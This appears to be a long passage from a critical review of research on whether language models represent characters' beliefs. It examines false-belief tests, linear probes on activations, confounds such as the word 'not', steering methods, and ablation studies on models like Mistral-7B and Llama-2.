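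De Haan and colleagues' stories give limited protection against answers learned in training, because most of them follow Ullman's closely, with a flower, a suitcase and a chest in place of a cat, a box and a basket. A model that had learned from Ullman's paper how such stories should end would probably do well on them too. The reasoning models can clearly identify this kind of story, since their reasoning sometimes describes it as a false-belief test.

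The two failures are the best evidence against the suspicion that models improved because developers trained them on Ullman's paper. The paper included the stories about glass containers and the cat sitting on the box, along with the expected answers, so training on it should have improved performance on these two changes as well. Instead, models passed nearly everything else and scored close to zero on these two. Training could still have affected the results more generally, since the web contains far more copies of the ordinary Sally-Anne story, where the character always looks in the old place, than of Ullman's exceptions.

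Ackerman's game is better protected against memorisation, because a model can't pass it by recognising a plot. The surest safeguard is to test a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2, since anyone can search that text for a test story. Only the companies that made GPT-5 and Claude can search those models' training text.

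## Whether a probe reads a belief, and whether the reading survives rewording

Probing avoids some of the problems with altered stories because the researcher doesn't have to interpret a model's answer to an ambiguous question, but she does have to interpret the probe. A probe will use anything in the activations that predicts its label. In the Noor stories, the label "Noor believes the statement" always agrees with "the statement names the milk Noor last saw in the pitcher". It also agrees with a rule that has nothing to do with minds, which takes the statement's truth value and reverses it if the final sentence contains the word "not".

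### The label as a product of two facts

Let *s* be 1 if the statement is true of the pitcher (almond milk) and −1 if it is false (oat milk). Let *n* be 1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't. She believes the statement exactly when *s* and *n* are equal, so the protagonist label, written as 1 for true and −1 for false, is the product *p* = *s* × *n*.

Suppose a linear classifier takes only *s* and *n* as inputs. It computes the score *as* + *cn* + *b* and predicts that Noor believes the statement when the score is positive.

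| Noor | Statement | *s* | *n* | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sees the swap | almond milk | 1 | 1 | 1 | *a* + *c* + *b* |
| sees the swap | oat milk | −1 | 1 | −1 | −*a* + *c* + *b* |
| does not see it | almond milk | 1 | −1 | −1 | *a* − *c* + *b* |
| does not see it | oat milk | −1 | −1 | 1 | −*a* − *c* + *b* |

The scores add up to 2*b* both in the two cases where she believes the statement and in the two where she doesn't. A perfect classifier would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, but they are equal. A classifier that uses the two facts separately can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. The rule "she believes it if it is true and she saw the swap" gets three right and fails only when she wrongly believes there is oat milk.

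Logistic regression wouldn't even find that rule, because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, not the number of errors. When the four cases are equally common, neither the statement's truth nor whether Noor saw the swap predicts her belief by itself. She believes half of the true statements and half of the false ones, and half of the statements whether or not she saw the swap. The slope of the loss at zero weights depends on the sums of *p* × *s*, *p* × *n* and *p* over the four cases, which equal the sums of *n*, *s* and *p*. These are all zero, so the slope is zero too. Since the loss has only one minimum, the fitted probe has zero weights, gives every case a probability of ½ and has an accuracy of 50%.

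This makes the 75% benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used for Mistral-7B demanding. A probe on two separate facts could reach 75% only if its weights happened to be favorable, and averaging over 100 random splits removes most of that chance effect. Heads that passed 75%, even by a small margin, must therefore have encoded some of the combination of the two facts.

Real training sets are never perfectly balanced across the four cases, and the fitted probe gets the more common cases right and the rarer ones wrong. If the dataset is balanced overall, the cases that are too common in the training texts are too rare in the held-out ones, so the probe does slightly worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues found accuracies below 50% in the early layers of every model. They attribute these to overfitting, and report that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and raised all such scores to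 50%. The two explanations are compatible, because a probe that memorises the details of one story will tend to misjudge held-out versions of that story, which have the opposite labels.

If *p* = *s* × *n*, then *n* = *s* × *p*. Zhu and colleagues plotted the activations of some heads in two dimensions and found that one straight line separated the oracle labels and another separated the protagonist labels. In an ideal plot of that kind, no straight line could separate the stories in which Noor saw the swap from those in which she didn't. So we can't tell from a belief being linearly readable which of the three quantities the model worked out from the other two.

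Still, the combination is worth finding, because a model can evidently be given both facts and fail to combine them. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) told models what each character had perceived and then asked what the characters believed. The extra information hardly helped, and the models still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones.

### Combinations with no obvious use

Going from "the model combined the two facts" to "the model represents a belief" assumes that models combine facts only when the result is useful. A 2024 post by the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, casts doubt on this assumption. The XOR (exclusive or) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Noor's label is the opposite of an XOR, but a linear probe that reads one also reads the other if the signs of its weights are flipped.

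Marks gave Llama-2-13B true and false statements about where cities are, half of them containing the word "not". He put "Alice:" before half the statements and "Bob:" before the rest, then trained linear probes on the activations at the final full stop. A probe read the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" almost perfectly, though it is hard to see why a model would need it. Marks had set out to disprove that a probe could do this. When he scrambled the model's weights, the probe's accuracy never exceeded 75%, so the near-perfect result depends on what the model learned in training.

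Bortoletto and colleagues' probes read Noor's belief from Llama-2-13B's activations with only about 80% accuracy. A pointless combination was apparently easier to read from those activations than the belief was.

The two versions of the Noor story differ only in "sees" and "does not see", so you can get the protagonist label by reversing the truth of the statement when "not" appears. In the discussion under the post, one reader suggested that a model may capture the effect of a negation by combining other features with "not". Marks agreed that a model might have learned to do this routinely. Such a model could score well on the protagonist label without representing anything about Noor's mind.

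There is some counterevidence from another reader's preliminary attempt to repeat the result on a different model, using the presence of the word "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but never exceeded 75% on the combination, the most one would expect if the model hadn't combined them. This is relevant to belief probes because whether a statement is true of a story is more like the sentiment of a review than the presence of a word, since it has to be inferred. Models may combine simple features of the wording freely but combine inferred features only when doing so is useful.

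As a direct comparison, researchers could add an irrelevant sentence to each BigToM story, either "It is raining" or "It is not raining", and train the usual probes to predict the product of the weather and the truth of the statement. If those probes did about as well as the ones for Noor's belief, the success of the belief probes would need no special explanation. The result is hard to predict for Mistral-7B, whose best heads beat 75% by three points or less.

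### What the existing controls rule out

Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls and concluded from them that their probes capture "structured belief representations rather than spurious correlations". I think the controls support the claim that the representations are structured, but not the claim that they represent beliefs.

One control shuffled the labels randomly, and the probes then did no better than chance. This shows that the high scores didn't come merely from trying many layers and fitting thousands of weights. But shuffling breaks every relationship between text and label, including spurious ones, so a probe that relied on the word "not" would also fall to chance.

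The other control uses smaller probes. Bortoletto and colleagues gave the probes only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. The activations in the Llama-2 models have 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions, but a small number of components was generally enough to recover most of the accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the probes depended on memorising their training texts with thousands of adjustable weights. Accuracy again fell to chance when they shuffled the labels for these smaller probes.

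The result does not rule out a pointless combination, even though we would expect one to leave only a faint trace. In Marks's data, the combination of "Alice" and "not" became visible from about the seventh component on. It was fainter than "Alice" and "not" themselves, which appeared in the third and first components respectively, but a probe with a hundred components would easily have included it. Only high accuracy with two or three components would count against this explanation.

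### Training on one cue and testing on another

A better control would change how the reader learns that Noor doesn't know about the swap. One could train a probe on the usual stories, then test it without retraining on stories that use a different cue, such as her absence. The table gives the expected accuracy if the probe reads her belief, if it reads what she last saw, or if it only reverses the truth of the statement when "not" appears. "Same" means the same accuracy as on the original stories.

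| Test stories | Belief | What she last saw | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor is in the storeroom during the swap, or beside the coworker watching | same | same | about 50% |
| Noor misses the swap, or does not miss it | same | same | far below 50% |
| Noor doesn't see the swap, and later a colleague either tells her about it or doesn't mention it | same | about 50% | about 50% |

Both versions in the last row contain "does not see", so a good test would also word the ending without a second "not", for example by having the colleague talk about the weather.

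The pair with "misses" and "does not miss" is the most useful because it reverses the connection between negation and ignorance, so "not" appears when the character knows what happened. A probe that depended on the word "not" would be wrong nearly every time on this pair, while the accuracy of a probe that had become unreliable would fall towards 50%.

Marks gives a general reason to expect a probe trained on stories with only one kind of cue to fail on the other kind. Let *k* be 1 for stories about seeing and −1 for stories about absence. If every training story is about seeing, *p* and *p* × *k* are always equal. Suppose the activations contain both, in separate directions and equally strongly. Logistic regression then gives them equal weight, and the probe's score is proportional to *p* + *p* × *k*. In stories about absence, this sum is *p* − *p* = 0, so the probe does no better than chance.

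One reader replied that the probe could still work. If the activations vary only half as much with *p* × *k* as with *p*, the regression also gives the *p* × *k* direction about half the weight, so its contribution is a quarter as large. The score then falls from 1.25*p* in the training stories to 0.75*p* in the new ones, which still has the right sign. Marks's own probe for the truth of statements that began with "Alice:" also worked when they began with "Bob:", but Marks's probes transferred much less well from plain statements to negated ones.

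Zhu and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained separate probes for each of BigToM's three tasks, and in the backward-belief stories the character's next action reveals what she believes, rather than a sentence about seeing. The same heads tended to be the most accurate across tasks, and their probes found similar directions. However, the directions they compared were for the label "the protagonist believes the statement, but it is false". Part of that label is that the statement is false, which all three tasks have in common, so the similarity may have little to do with belief. Running the forward-belief probes on the backward-belief texts without retraining them would be an easy way to check.

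They also traced which words of a story most affect these directions, and found strong effects from the protagonist's aims and first actions, the event that changes the situation, and the sentence about whether she noticed it. A representation of her belief should depend on those parts of the story, but so should any other product of *s* and *n*.

Steele and colleagues come closest to a control that changes the cue, although they changed activations instead of training a probe. Some of their texts state a belief outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), and in others the model must infer it from what a character saw. They looked for a small set of directions that controlled the model's answers about stated beliefs, then tested them on inferred beliefs. In base models, directions found with one kind of text had 74 to 97% of their usual effect on the other kind. In an instruction-tuned model,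 transfer from stated to inferred beliefs dropped to 47%, while the reverse stayed at 89%.

This is good evidence that a model stores something in common for beliefs it learns about in different ways, but what it stores may not be a belief. The same directions changed answers about the cup's real colour roughly as strongly as answers about what Anna thinks, so they seem to encode a colour but not whose view it is.

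### Four changes of wording

If a model represents what Noor believes, a probe should still be able to read that belief after the text changes in ways that don't affect it. Bortoletto and colleagues made four such changes.

| Change | What they added | Expected effect | Accuracy for the protagonist's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ten random tokens before the statement | harmful | generally lower |
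| Misleading | a statement from another story, such as "The water valve is closed" | harmful | lower in every model |
| Time specification | "In the end," at the start of the statement | helpful | generally lower |
| Initial belief | a sentence before the swap saying that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | helpful | higher |

Probes for the oracle belief lost little accuracy. The misleading statement affected them most, and even then they stayed around 95% accurate. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent the facts of a story robustly but that their representations of other people's beliefs are "brittle". *Agentic Large Language Models* links this to the critics' findings and takes it to show that models' representations are brittle as well as their answers.

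The misleading statement is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the example that Bortoletto and colleagues print, the statement about the water valve comes last, and the probe reads the activations at the last token, so it has to recover what Noor thinks about the milk from the end of a sentence about the valve. Later words can't affect earlier positions, so the activations at the end of the statement about milk are the same as they would be without the extra sentence, and a probe reading there would do as well as before. The model still has the information at that earlier position but doesn't carry all of it forward to the last token.

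The probe does still read the oracle belief after rewording. The protagonist label may be more fragile partly because it depends on two facts. Suppose that added text makes the model's record of each fact wrong 5% of the time, independently. The oracle label depends only on whether the statement is true, so its accuracy would be 95%. The protagonist label comes out right if both facts are right or both are wrong, so its accuracy would be 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. We should expect some extra fragility from any combination of two facts, whether or not it is a belief. A larger drop would need another explanation.

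Accuracy generally fell when the time was specified, and this result is harder to dismiss. Adding the three words "in the end" doesn't change what Noor believes and, if anything, should prevent confusion between her belief at the start and at the end. Of the changes, this one most resembles ordinary rewording.

Stating the initial belief raised accuracy, but copying that belief can't fully explain the gain. A probe that only compared the final statement with the belief stated earlier would be right whenever Noor missed the swap and wrong whenever she saw it, averaging 50%. The model still had to track the swap and whether she saw it.

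The statements in these examples begin with "Noor believes", whereas Zhu and colleagues' statements are only about the milk. With the "Noor believes" wording, the protagonist label only records whether the last sentence is true, so a general-purpose probe for truth could predict it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may instead track how coherent or likely a text is. This matters less here, because a model has to be sensitive to what Noor would believe to distinguish the ending that makes "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk" coherent from the one that doesn't.

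An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), describes repeating the probing experiments for each wording, which suggests that the researchers trained new probes each time. If so, the drops show that the belief became harder to read even for a probe fitted to the new wording. They don't show how a probe trained on the original wording would have done, though it would probably have done worse.

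These results don't yet connect the probes to Ullman's altered stories. A good representation should stay the same under Bortoletto and colleagues' changes, which don't affect the right answer, but should change under Ullman's, which reverse it. A probe could pass either test and fail the other. For example, a probe that read only the word "not" might stay accurate when ten random tokens are added, but fail when the bag in the story is made transparent.

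### Probing and questioning the same model

Probing studies and critics' tests on altered stories have mostly used different models as well as different stories. The critics' results come mainly from OpenAI models whose weights aren't public, so outsiders can't train probes on them. The probing studies used open models and BigToM, which has no stories about transparent containers. Llama-2-70B is the main model that both have studied. It failed most of Strachan and colleagues' altered stories. Bortoletto and colleagues could read protagonists' beliefs from it well, but they used different stories.

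No published study seems to have both probed and questioned one model on the same altered stories. The closest, *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026), uses pictures. It tests four open models that take both images and text, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. In its grid world, two agents hold levers that open gates, and a traveller has to pass through both gates. Each agent can see only part of the grid. The event in question, such as the traveller crossing, happens in half of the designs and not in the other half, which makes it possible to detect models that always give the same answer.

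Majumdar and colleagues count an agent's belief as whether it saw the event. They probed for this, and also asked the models.

| Model | Probe | Answers, event in view | Answers, event out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 82% | 100% | 20% |
| Gemma-4 | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 78% | 80% | 20% |
| InternVL2.5 | 93% | 89% | 2% |

The models' answers depended mostly on whether the event happened, not on whether the agent could see it. They correctly answered no when it didn't happen, but when it did, they usually answered that the agent saw it. They were therefore right in three of the four kinds of scene, and usually wrong when the event happened out of the agent's view.

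This result is only limited support for the view that probes reveal what answers hide, because a probe could score well above chance by detecting the word "not". The probe had to distinguish a correct statement, such as "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing", from its negation. In three of the four kinds of scene, the agent doesn't see the event, because it is out of view or never happens, so the correct statement is the one with "not" in it. If the four kinds are about equally common, a probe that detected only the "not" would score 75%. Two of the four probes did little better than that, though the other two did much better. Accuracy fell to chance when Majumdar and colleagues shuffled the labels, but that would happen whether the probe was reading a belief or only detecting the "not".

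The answers also depended heavily on the question's wording. When Majumdar and colleagues asked whether the agent *knew* the event had happened, the same models correctly distinguished events in view from events out of view. Models are similarly inconsistent in text. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a story in which Mary picks up a can of chips and doesn't know they are mouldy. Models correctly answer that she is unaware of the mould, but then often predict that she will report it instead of paying.

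### A test on altered stories

The most important number is the share of stories where the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, and it can't be calculated from separate averages for probes and answers. On false-belief stories, Mistral-7B's best probe was right 76% of the time and its answers 33% of the time. If both figures had come from the same stories, the probe would have been right and the answer wrong in at least 76 + 67 − 100 = 43% of them, and at most 67%. Both would have been right in 9% to 33%. Narrowing these ranges requires the probe's result and the model's answer for each story.

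For altered stories, the four possible outcomes favour different views.

| Probe | Answer | Likely explanation | Who would expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | The model works out the belief and reports it. | Either side, for stories the model passes |
| right | wrong | The belief is in the activations, but something else decides the answer. | Those who think answers hide an ability |
| wrong | wrong | The same narrow rule produces the reading and the answer, or the model missed what the character can see. | The critics |
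| wrong | right | The probe learned something that the model doesn't rely on. | Neither side |

A model that fails an altered story falls into one of the two rows with a wrong answer, so the useful figure is the probe's accuracy on failed stories. If that accuracy stayed close to its level on ordinary stories, the critics would have to explain how a model that only follows a rule like "the character believes the label" could represent the exception. If it fell far below 50%, the probe would be reading the rule's output. The defenders could still reply that the model can reason about beliefs but failed to infer that the character could see inside the container.

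Researchers could test that reply by training a second probe to read whether the character perceives what is in the container, and running it on the same stories. If Keller and Eisenmann are right to blame gaps in models' knowledge of the world, this probe should also be wrong. If it correctly reads that Sam can see the popcorn while the belief probe still reads "chocolate", the model has failed to infer belief from perception, which is a failure of theory of mind.

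People who think the dispute depends on definitions wouldn't expect any particular row to dominate, but they would disagree about what to call the result. If the probe reads the belief correctly and the model still answers wrongly, the result would meet Harding's information criterion but not her criterion of use. Someone who requires only the first would count it as a representation.

For this test, researchers would have to train the probe on ordinary stories and then leave it unchanged, since a probe retrained on altered stories could simply learn how the word "transparent" changes the labels. The probe would also need to pass the test with different cues first. Otherwise, a wrong reading might mean only that all its training stories contained "sees" or "does not see".

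Each story with a transparent container also needs a version with an opaque one. When John can see the cat through the plastic, his belief is true, so a probe that had accidentally learned the oracle belief would get the story right, but it would get the opaque version wrong. Counting a pair as correct only when the probe reads both versions correctly, as BigToM's Both score does for answers, removes this problem.

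The choice of model also matters. Mistral-7B usually reports the facts, so it might pass the transparent stories without tracking what the character believes. A suitable model passes the ordinary stories and fails the altered ones. Llama-2-70B is one candidate, and a more recent one with public weights is DeepSeek's R1, which scored zero on both of de Haan and colleagues' flower stories. But R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers would need to probe it before it has written anything about what the character thinks. After that, the probe might only be reading the model's own words.

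The probe's reading and the model's answer should also come from the same run, but Zhu and colleagues probed texts without a question. A probe can still work when the format changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied a truth probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format, where it scored close to the ceiling of about 0.98. A belief probe, which is less accurate, might not transfer as well.

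The answers need the same protection against shortcuts. Steele and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes about a cup's colour. The model was right 94% of the time when the text mentioned only one colour, because it could just repeat that colour, but only 28% of the time when the text mentioned both the believed and the real colour.

Finally, the test would need more stories than the critics have used so far. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points when measured on 15 stories of one type, which is about the average in Shapira and colleagues' transfer set. The standard error would fall to 3.5 points with 200 stories, the number of templates in BigToM.

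## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers test whether a belief that a probe can read affects a model's answers by steering the model and checking whether the answers change. Steering has greatly improved some models' scores on BigToM, though part of the improvement has little to do with beliefs.

### Steering along a probe's direction

Zhu and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a method that other researchers had developed to make models answer more truthfully. They ranked Mistral-7B's 1,024 attention heads by the accuracy of their probes and kept the best 16. Whenever the model produced a token, they added a fixed push to the output of those heads. In each layer, this gives

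x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕx) + ασₕθₕ), summed over the heads h.

Here x is the residual stream before the heads add to it, and x′ is the stream afterwards. Pₕ converts the stream into the smaller set of numbers that head h works with, Attₕ is the head's normal operation of fetching information from other positions, and Qₕ converts the result back. The push is the term ασₕθₕ, which is zero for heads outside the chosen 16. θₕ is the direction, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength. With α = 5, the head's output moves five standard deviations along θₕ.

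They compared random directions with three taken from probes. The first raises the protagonist probe's confidence that the statement is true, and the second lowers the oracle probe's confidence that it is true. The third comes from the probe with four labels and points towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle". In the Noor story, the oat-milk statement has this label when Noor misses the swap.

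The table gives the results on forward belief. The last column is the share of stories with both versions wrong, calculated as 100 − TB − FB + Both.

| Model and direction | TB | FB | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% | 3% |
| random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 2% |
| protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% | 3% |
| reversed oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% | 8% |
| joint | 85% | 66% | 58% | 7% |
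| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| random | 72% | 49% | 40% | 19% |
| protagonist | 73% | 50% | 42% | 19% |
| reversed oracle | 65% | 46% | 44% | 33% |
| joint | 63% | 74% | 38% | 1% |

The joint direction doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on false beliefs but lowered its accuracy on true ones by ten points. Random directions made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from simply disturbing those heads. The joint direction left Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at about 57.5%.

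The protagonist direction did not help Mistral-7B either, which counts against the idea that the model relies on what the protagonist probe reads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts overrode it. Weakening that signal by reversing the oracle direction raised FB from 33% to 49%, which supports their suggestion. The interference explanation of Mistral-7B's errors also predicts this increase.

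### Why a higher false-belief score can mislead

Accuracy on false beliefs can rise because a model tracks beliefs better, or because it has become more likely to give the outdated answer regardless of what the character saw. The Both score helps distinguish these explanations, because only a model that responds to what Noor saw can answer both versions correctly based on their content.

By this measure, the joint direction helped Mistral-7B much more than DeepSeek-7B. Mistral-7B rose from 31% to 58% on Both, while DeepSeek-7B gained 27 points on FB but only one on Both. The share of stories in which DeepSeek-7B got only the false-belief version right rose from 10% to 36%, so in many stories it had started giving the outdated answer to both versions. Random directions gave it a slightly higher score on Both than the joint direction did.

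However, a model may be able to raise its score on Both by favoring one letter. Zhu and colleagues print five stories in both versions, and in each the right option has the same letter both times. If this holds throughout the test, a model that always picked "a" would get both versions right in about half the stories, far above the 25% expected from guessing, and both wrong in the rest. The table's last column, the share of stories with both versions wrong, helps to detect such a preference. Reversing the oracle direction gave DeepSeek-7B its best score on Both, 44%, but also nearly doubled that share, so some of the gain may come from a preference for one letter. Such a preference can't explain Mistral-7B's gain from the joint direction, since it got both versions wrong in only 7% of stories.

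### What changed in Mistral-7B's answers

Zhu and colleagues print every forward-belief answer that steering along the joint direction changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. On 100 false-belief stories, steering corrected 33 of Mistral-7B's answers and made no right answer wrong. In 13 of the 33, the unsteered output already gave the right belief but the wrong letter, as in the story of Cheng and his projector. In three more, it described the character as unaware of the change or of the true state of things. Steering changed the stated belief in the other 17, so only about half of the improvement on false beliefs is clearly an improvement in the beliefs that the model attributes to characters.

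Steering spoiled ten true-belief answers. Three of them gave the right letter in a form that the grading program didn't accept. The other seven gave what the character had believed before seeing the change. In one story, a bonsai grower named Hiro watches the wind snap off his tree's overgrown branches. The steered model wrote that Hiro believes the tree has overgrown branches, and added "(initially)". Many of the corrected false-belief answers contain similar remarks, such as "before the power outage".

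These remarks suggest that the joint direction pushes the model towards how things stood before the change, or towards the character having missed it. The way Zhu and colleagues found the direction doesn't rule this out. The joint probe could have relied separately on the statement being false and on the character not noticing the change. Steering along such a direction would partly have the same effect as adding to the story that Noor didn't notice. This would explain why there were more right answers when she didn't notice and more wrong ones when she did.

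### Moving the direction to other stories

Zhu and colleagues then took the joint direction from the forward-belief stories and used it on BigToM's other two tasks.

| Task | Model | TB | FB | Both | Both, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward action | Mistral-7B | 92 → 90% | 30 → 40% | 26 → 33% | 26% |
| Forward action | DeepSeek-7B | 77 → 75% | 48 → 57% | 31 → 37% | 29% |
| Backward belief | Mistral-7B | 91 → 73% | 22 → 38% | 16 → 22% | 16% |
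| Backward belief | DeepSeek-7B | 64 → 57% | 50 → 57% | 29 → 28% | 32% |

The direction clearly affects answers on tasks other than the one it was found on, but it improves Both by at most seven points. On backward belief, Mistral-7B lost more accuracy on true beliefs than it gained on false ones. A direction found on the backward-belief stories themselves raised Both from 16% to 41%. If the model used one representation of belief in both tasks, we would expect the two directions to have more similar effects.

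On the ToMi stories, the transferred direction raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%. Its accuracy on all questions rose by less than two points, and a random direction lowered that accuracy by about the same amount.

### Contrastive activation addition

Bortoletto and colleagues got much larger improvements without training any probes. Their method, contrastive activation addition, takes each story p with a right completion c⁺ and a wrong one c⁻, and averages the difference in the residual stream at layer l over all the stories in a set D:

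vₗ = (1/|D|) Σ [aₗ(p, c⁺) − aₗ(p, c⁻)].

They add αvₗ to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. This takes much less work than inference-time intervention, because it needs only one vector per layer instead of a probe for every attention head. They compute the vectors from forward-belief stories and use them on all three tasks.

| Both, before → after | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
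|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 → 54% | 44 → 54% | 44 → 54% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55 → 57% | 37 → 53% | 55 → 57% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35 → 66% | 37 → 55% | 33 → 59% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 → 91% | 38 → 54% | 31 → 87% |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 → 95% | 48 → 73% | 32 → 83% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 → 89% | 52 → 60% | 52 → 80% |

Llama-2-13B-chat improved most. On forward belief, its true-belief accuracy rose from 84% to 97% and its false-belief accuracy from 56% to 94%, whereas Mistral-7B had improved on one and got worse on the other. All three scores came from the same strength and layer, and they imply that the steered model almost never got both versions of a story wrong. With inference-time intervention, the same model reached only 59% on Both.

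On backward belief, it scored 87% on Both, compared with 40% for GPT-4. It matched BigToM's answer key more often than people did on each version (97% against 82% on true beliefs, 94% against 72% on false ones). These scores may be somewhat inflated. Bortoletto and colleagues list a strength and a layer for each score, and these settings often differ within a row of results, as they do here. They describe no separate set of stories for choosing the settings. If they kept the best of many settings for each score, some of the gain would be luck.

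### Models that probably pick one letter

Some of the other gains are doubtful for a more basic reason. The models may have picked the same option for every story. Three Pythia models, with 1, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, had the same baseline as Llama-2-7B, 44% on all nine measures, and four models are very unlikely to have tracked beliefs equally well. If the right option is "b" in 44% of stories, a model that always picks "b" will score 44% on every measure. Switching to always picking "a" would raise its score to 56% without any improvement in tracking beliefs.

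Inference-time intervention raised Llama-2-7B from 44% to 54% on all six scores for forward action and backward belief, and raised Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B to 54% on all nine scores. The models probably switched their answers from one letter to the other in nearly every story, though Bortoletto and colleagues report the changes as gains of ten points.

Scores on Both therefore mean little unless they are clearly above 56%. The steered 13B and 70B models easily exceed that on forward belief, but on forward action they exceed it by less or not at all. Every Llama-2 model below 70B ended between 53% and 55% on forward action. Llama-2-13B reached its 55% when the researchers added the vector in the last of its 40 layers, which leaves the model almost no computation to work out what a character will do.

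Bortoletto and colleagues' results for the Pythia models also call for caution. Probes for the protagonist's belief did not clearly outperform probes trained on shuffled labels, yet steering still appeared to help. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 44% to 71% in Pythia-6.9B and from 41% to 56% in Pythia-70M, the smallest model. On Both, however, these models reached only 55% and 54%. Only Pythia-410M scored noticeably above the level of a letter habit, with 61% on forward belief and 60% on backward belief. Since steering raised false-belief scores in models with hardly any readable belief to strengthen, it must be doing something else at least some of the time.

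Bortoletto and colleagues also include a control task, in which an irrelevant event replaces the swap, to show that steering does no harm. For all 12 models, the scores and settings they report for this task are identical to those for true belief on the forward-belief task, so the control scores are not separate evidence.

### Explaining and training the improvement

Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, studied what contrastive activation addition changes inside a model. Steering Gemma-3-4B with this method raised its accuracy on 1,000 BigToM forward-belief scenarios from 32.5% to 46.7%. The researchers also ran probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning or perceiving an emotion. With steering, probe scores rose for emotional processes and fell for analytical ones. They conclude that language models succeed at theory of mind through emotional understanding,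 not analytical reasoning.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Adding a vector v to the activations changes the score of any linear probe with weights w by a fixed amount:

w · (x + αv) + b = (w · x + b) + αw · v.

Adding the vector v raises the emotion probes' readings at that layer whenever v points partly in their directions, even if the model doesn't use emotion to answer. To show that emotional processing caused the improvement, the researchers would have to block the change in the probes' readings and see the improvement disappear. If the 46.7% is accuracy on two-option questions, it is also still below the 50% expected from guessing.

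Li and colleagues motivate their method, CoSToM, with a practical example of the same gap. In one negotiation, a model correctly answers that the other side wants firewood, but then offers water when bargaining. When prompted to consider what the other side wants, it makes a sensible offer, so it had the information but didn't use it.

They call their remedy activation steering, but it involves training. As in their earlier experiment, a second copy of the model answers a question q about a speaker from the early-layer activations h of a first copy that has read the dialogue. The second copy's weights stay fixed, and the training minimises

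L = −log P(y | h, q),

where y is the correct answer. The error signal passes back through the fixed copy and adjusts small sets of added weights in the early layers of the first. The fixed copy then writes the next line of the dialogue from the improved activations.

Human judges scored how well the replies reflected the other speaker's mental state, on a scale from 0 to 1. CoSToM raised Llama-3-8B's score from 0.17 to 0.49. Training adapters across a much larger part of the model on the same examples gave 0.31, and prompting the model to infer the speaker's mental state before replying gave 0.28. This is good evidence that better information in the early layers can improve what a model writes. It is weaker evidence about the original model, because training on correct answers can add new information. After training, for example, the second copy's accuracy on one negotiator's desires, read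 from layer 24, rose from 2% to 51%.

### Readable without being causal

Adding a probe's direction to a model's activations can fail to steer the model even when the probe is almost perfectly accurate. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models at eight points during training, on tasks that had controlled answer formats and were unrelated to theory of mind. At each point, Xun trained a linear probe, added its direction to the activations, and compared the effect on the model's preference for the right answer with the effects of random directions of the same length.

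The probes were already almost perfect in every model after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Steering along the probes' directions had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps. It helped in one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, but the effect was gone by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons, we would expect about two to look significant by chance.

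The probe directions hardly ever became causal, although Xun describes representations as becoming readable before they become causal. A replication on two OLMo 2 models found a weaker form of the same pattern, and Xun rates the replication as weak evidence.

The comparison with belief probes is also imperfect. Xun's probes were probably reading something close to the wording, since a model that has barely started training can't infer much, whereas a character's belief has to be inferred. Xun also pushed the activations at a single place, while Zhu and colleagues pushed them in 16 heads. In the three largest models, even the biggest effect found anywhere in the study would not have exceeded the noise, so Xun could have missed small effects. Still, Xun's result makes the failure of Zhu and colleagues' protagonist direction less surprising, because later layers may use the same information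 along a different direction.

### Switching off the units that respond to minds

Removing something from a model is a more direct test of what the model normally relies on than steering, which adds something, and Harding's criterion of use requires removal. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, ran this kind of test on 20 open models, with a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions involved in thinking about other people.

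Researchers compared language models' activations on stories about mental states with their activations on similar stories that need no mindreading. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In the matching story, a printed bus schedule goes out of date when the departure time changes. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a belief. The researchers identified the units (single numbers in a layer's output) that differed most between the two kinds of story, set these units to zero, up to 1% of all units, and tested the models again.

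Accuracy fell on questions about theory of mind and on questions about pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Both drops were larger than those from switching off the same number of units that responded least to the difference. The researchers take this as "suggestive evidence" that models use some of the same machinery for both abilities.

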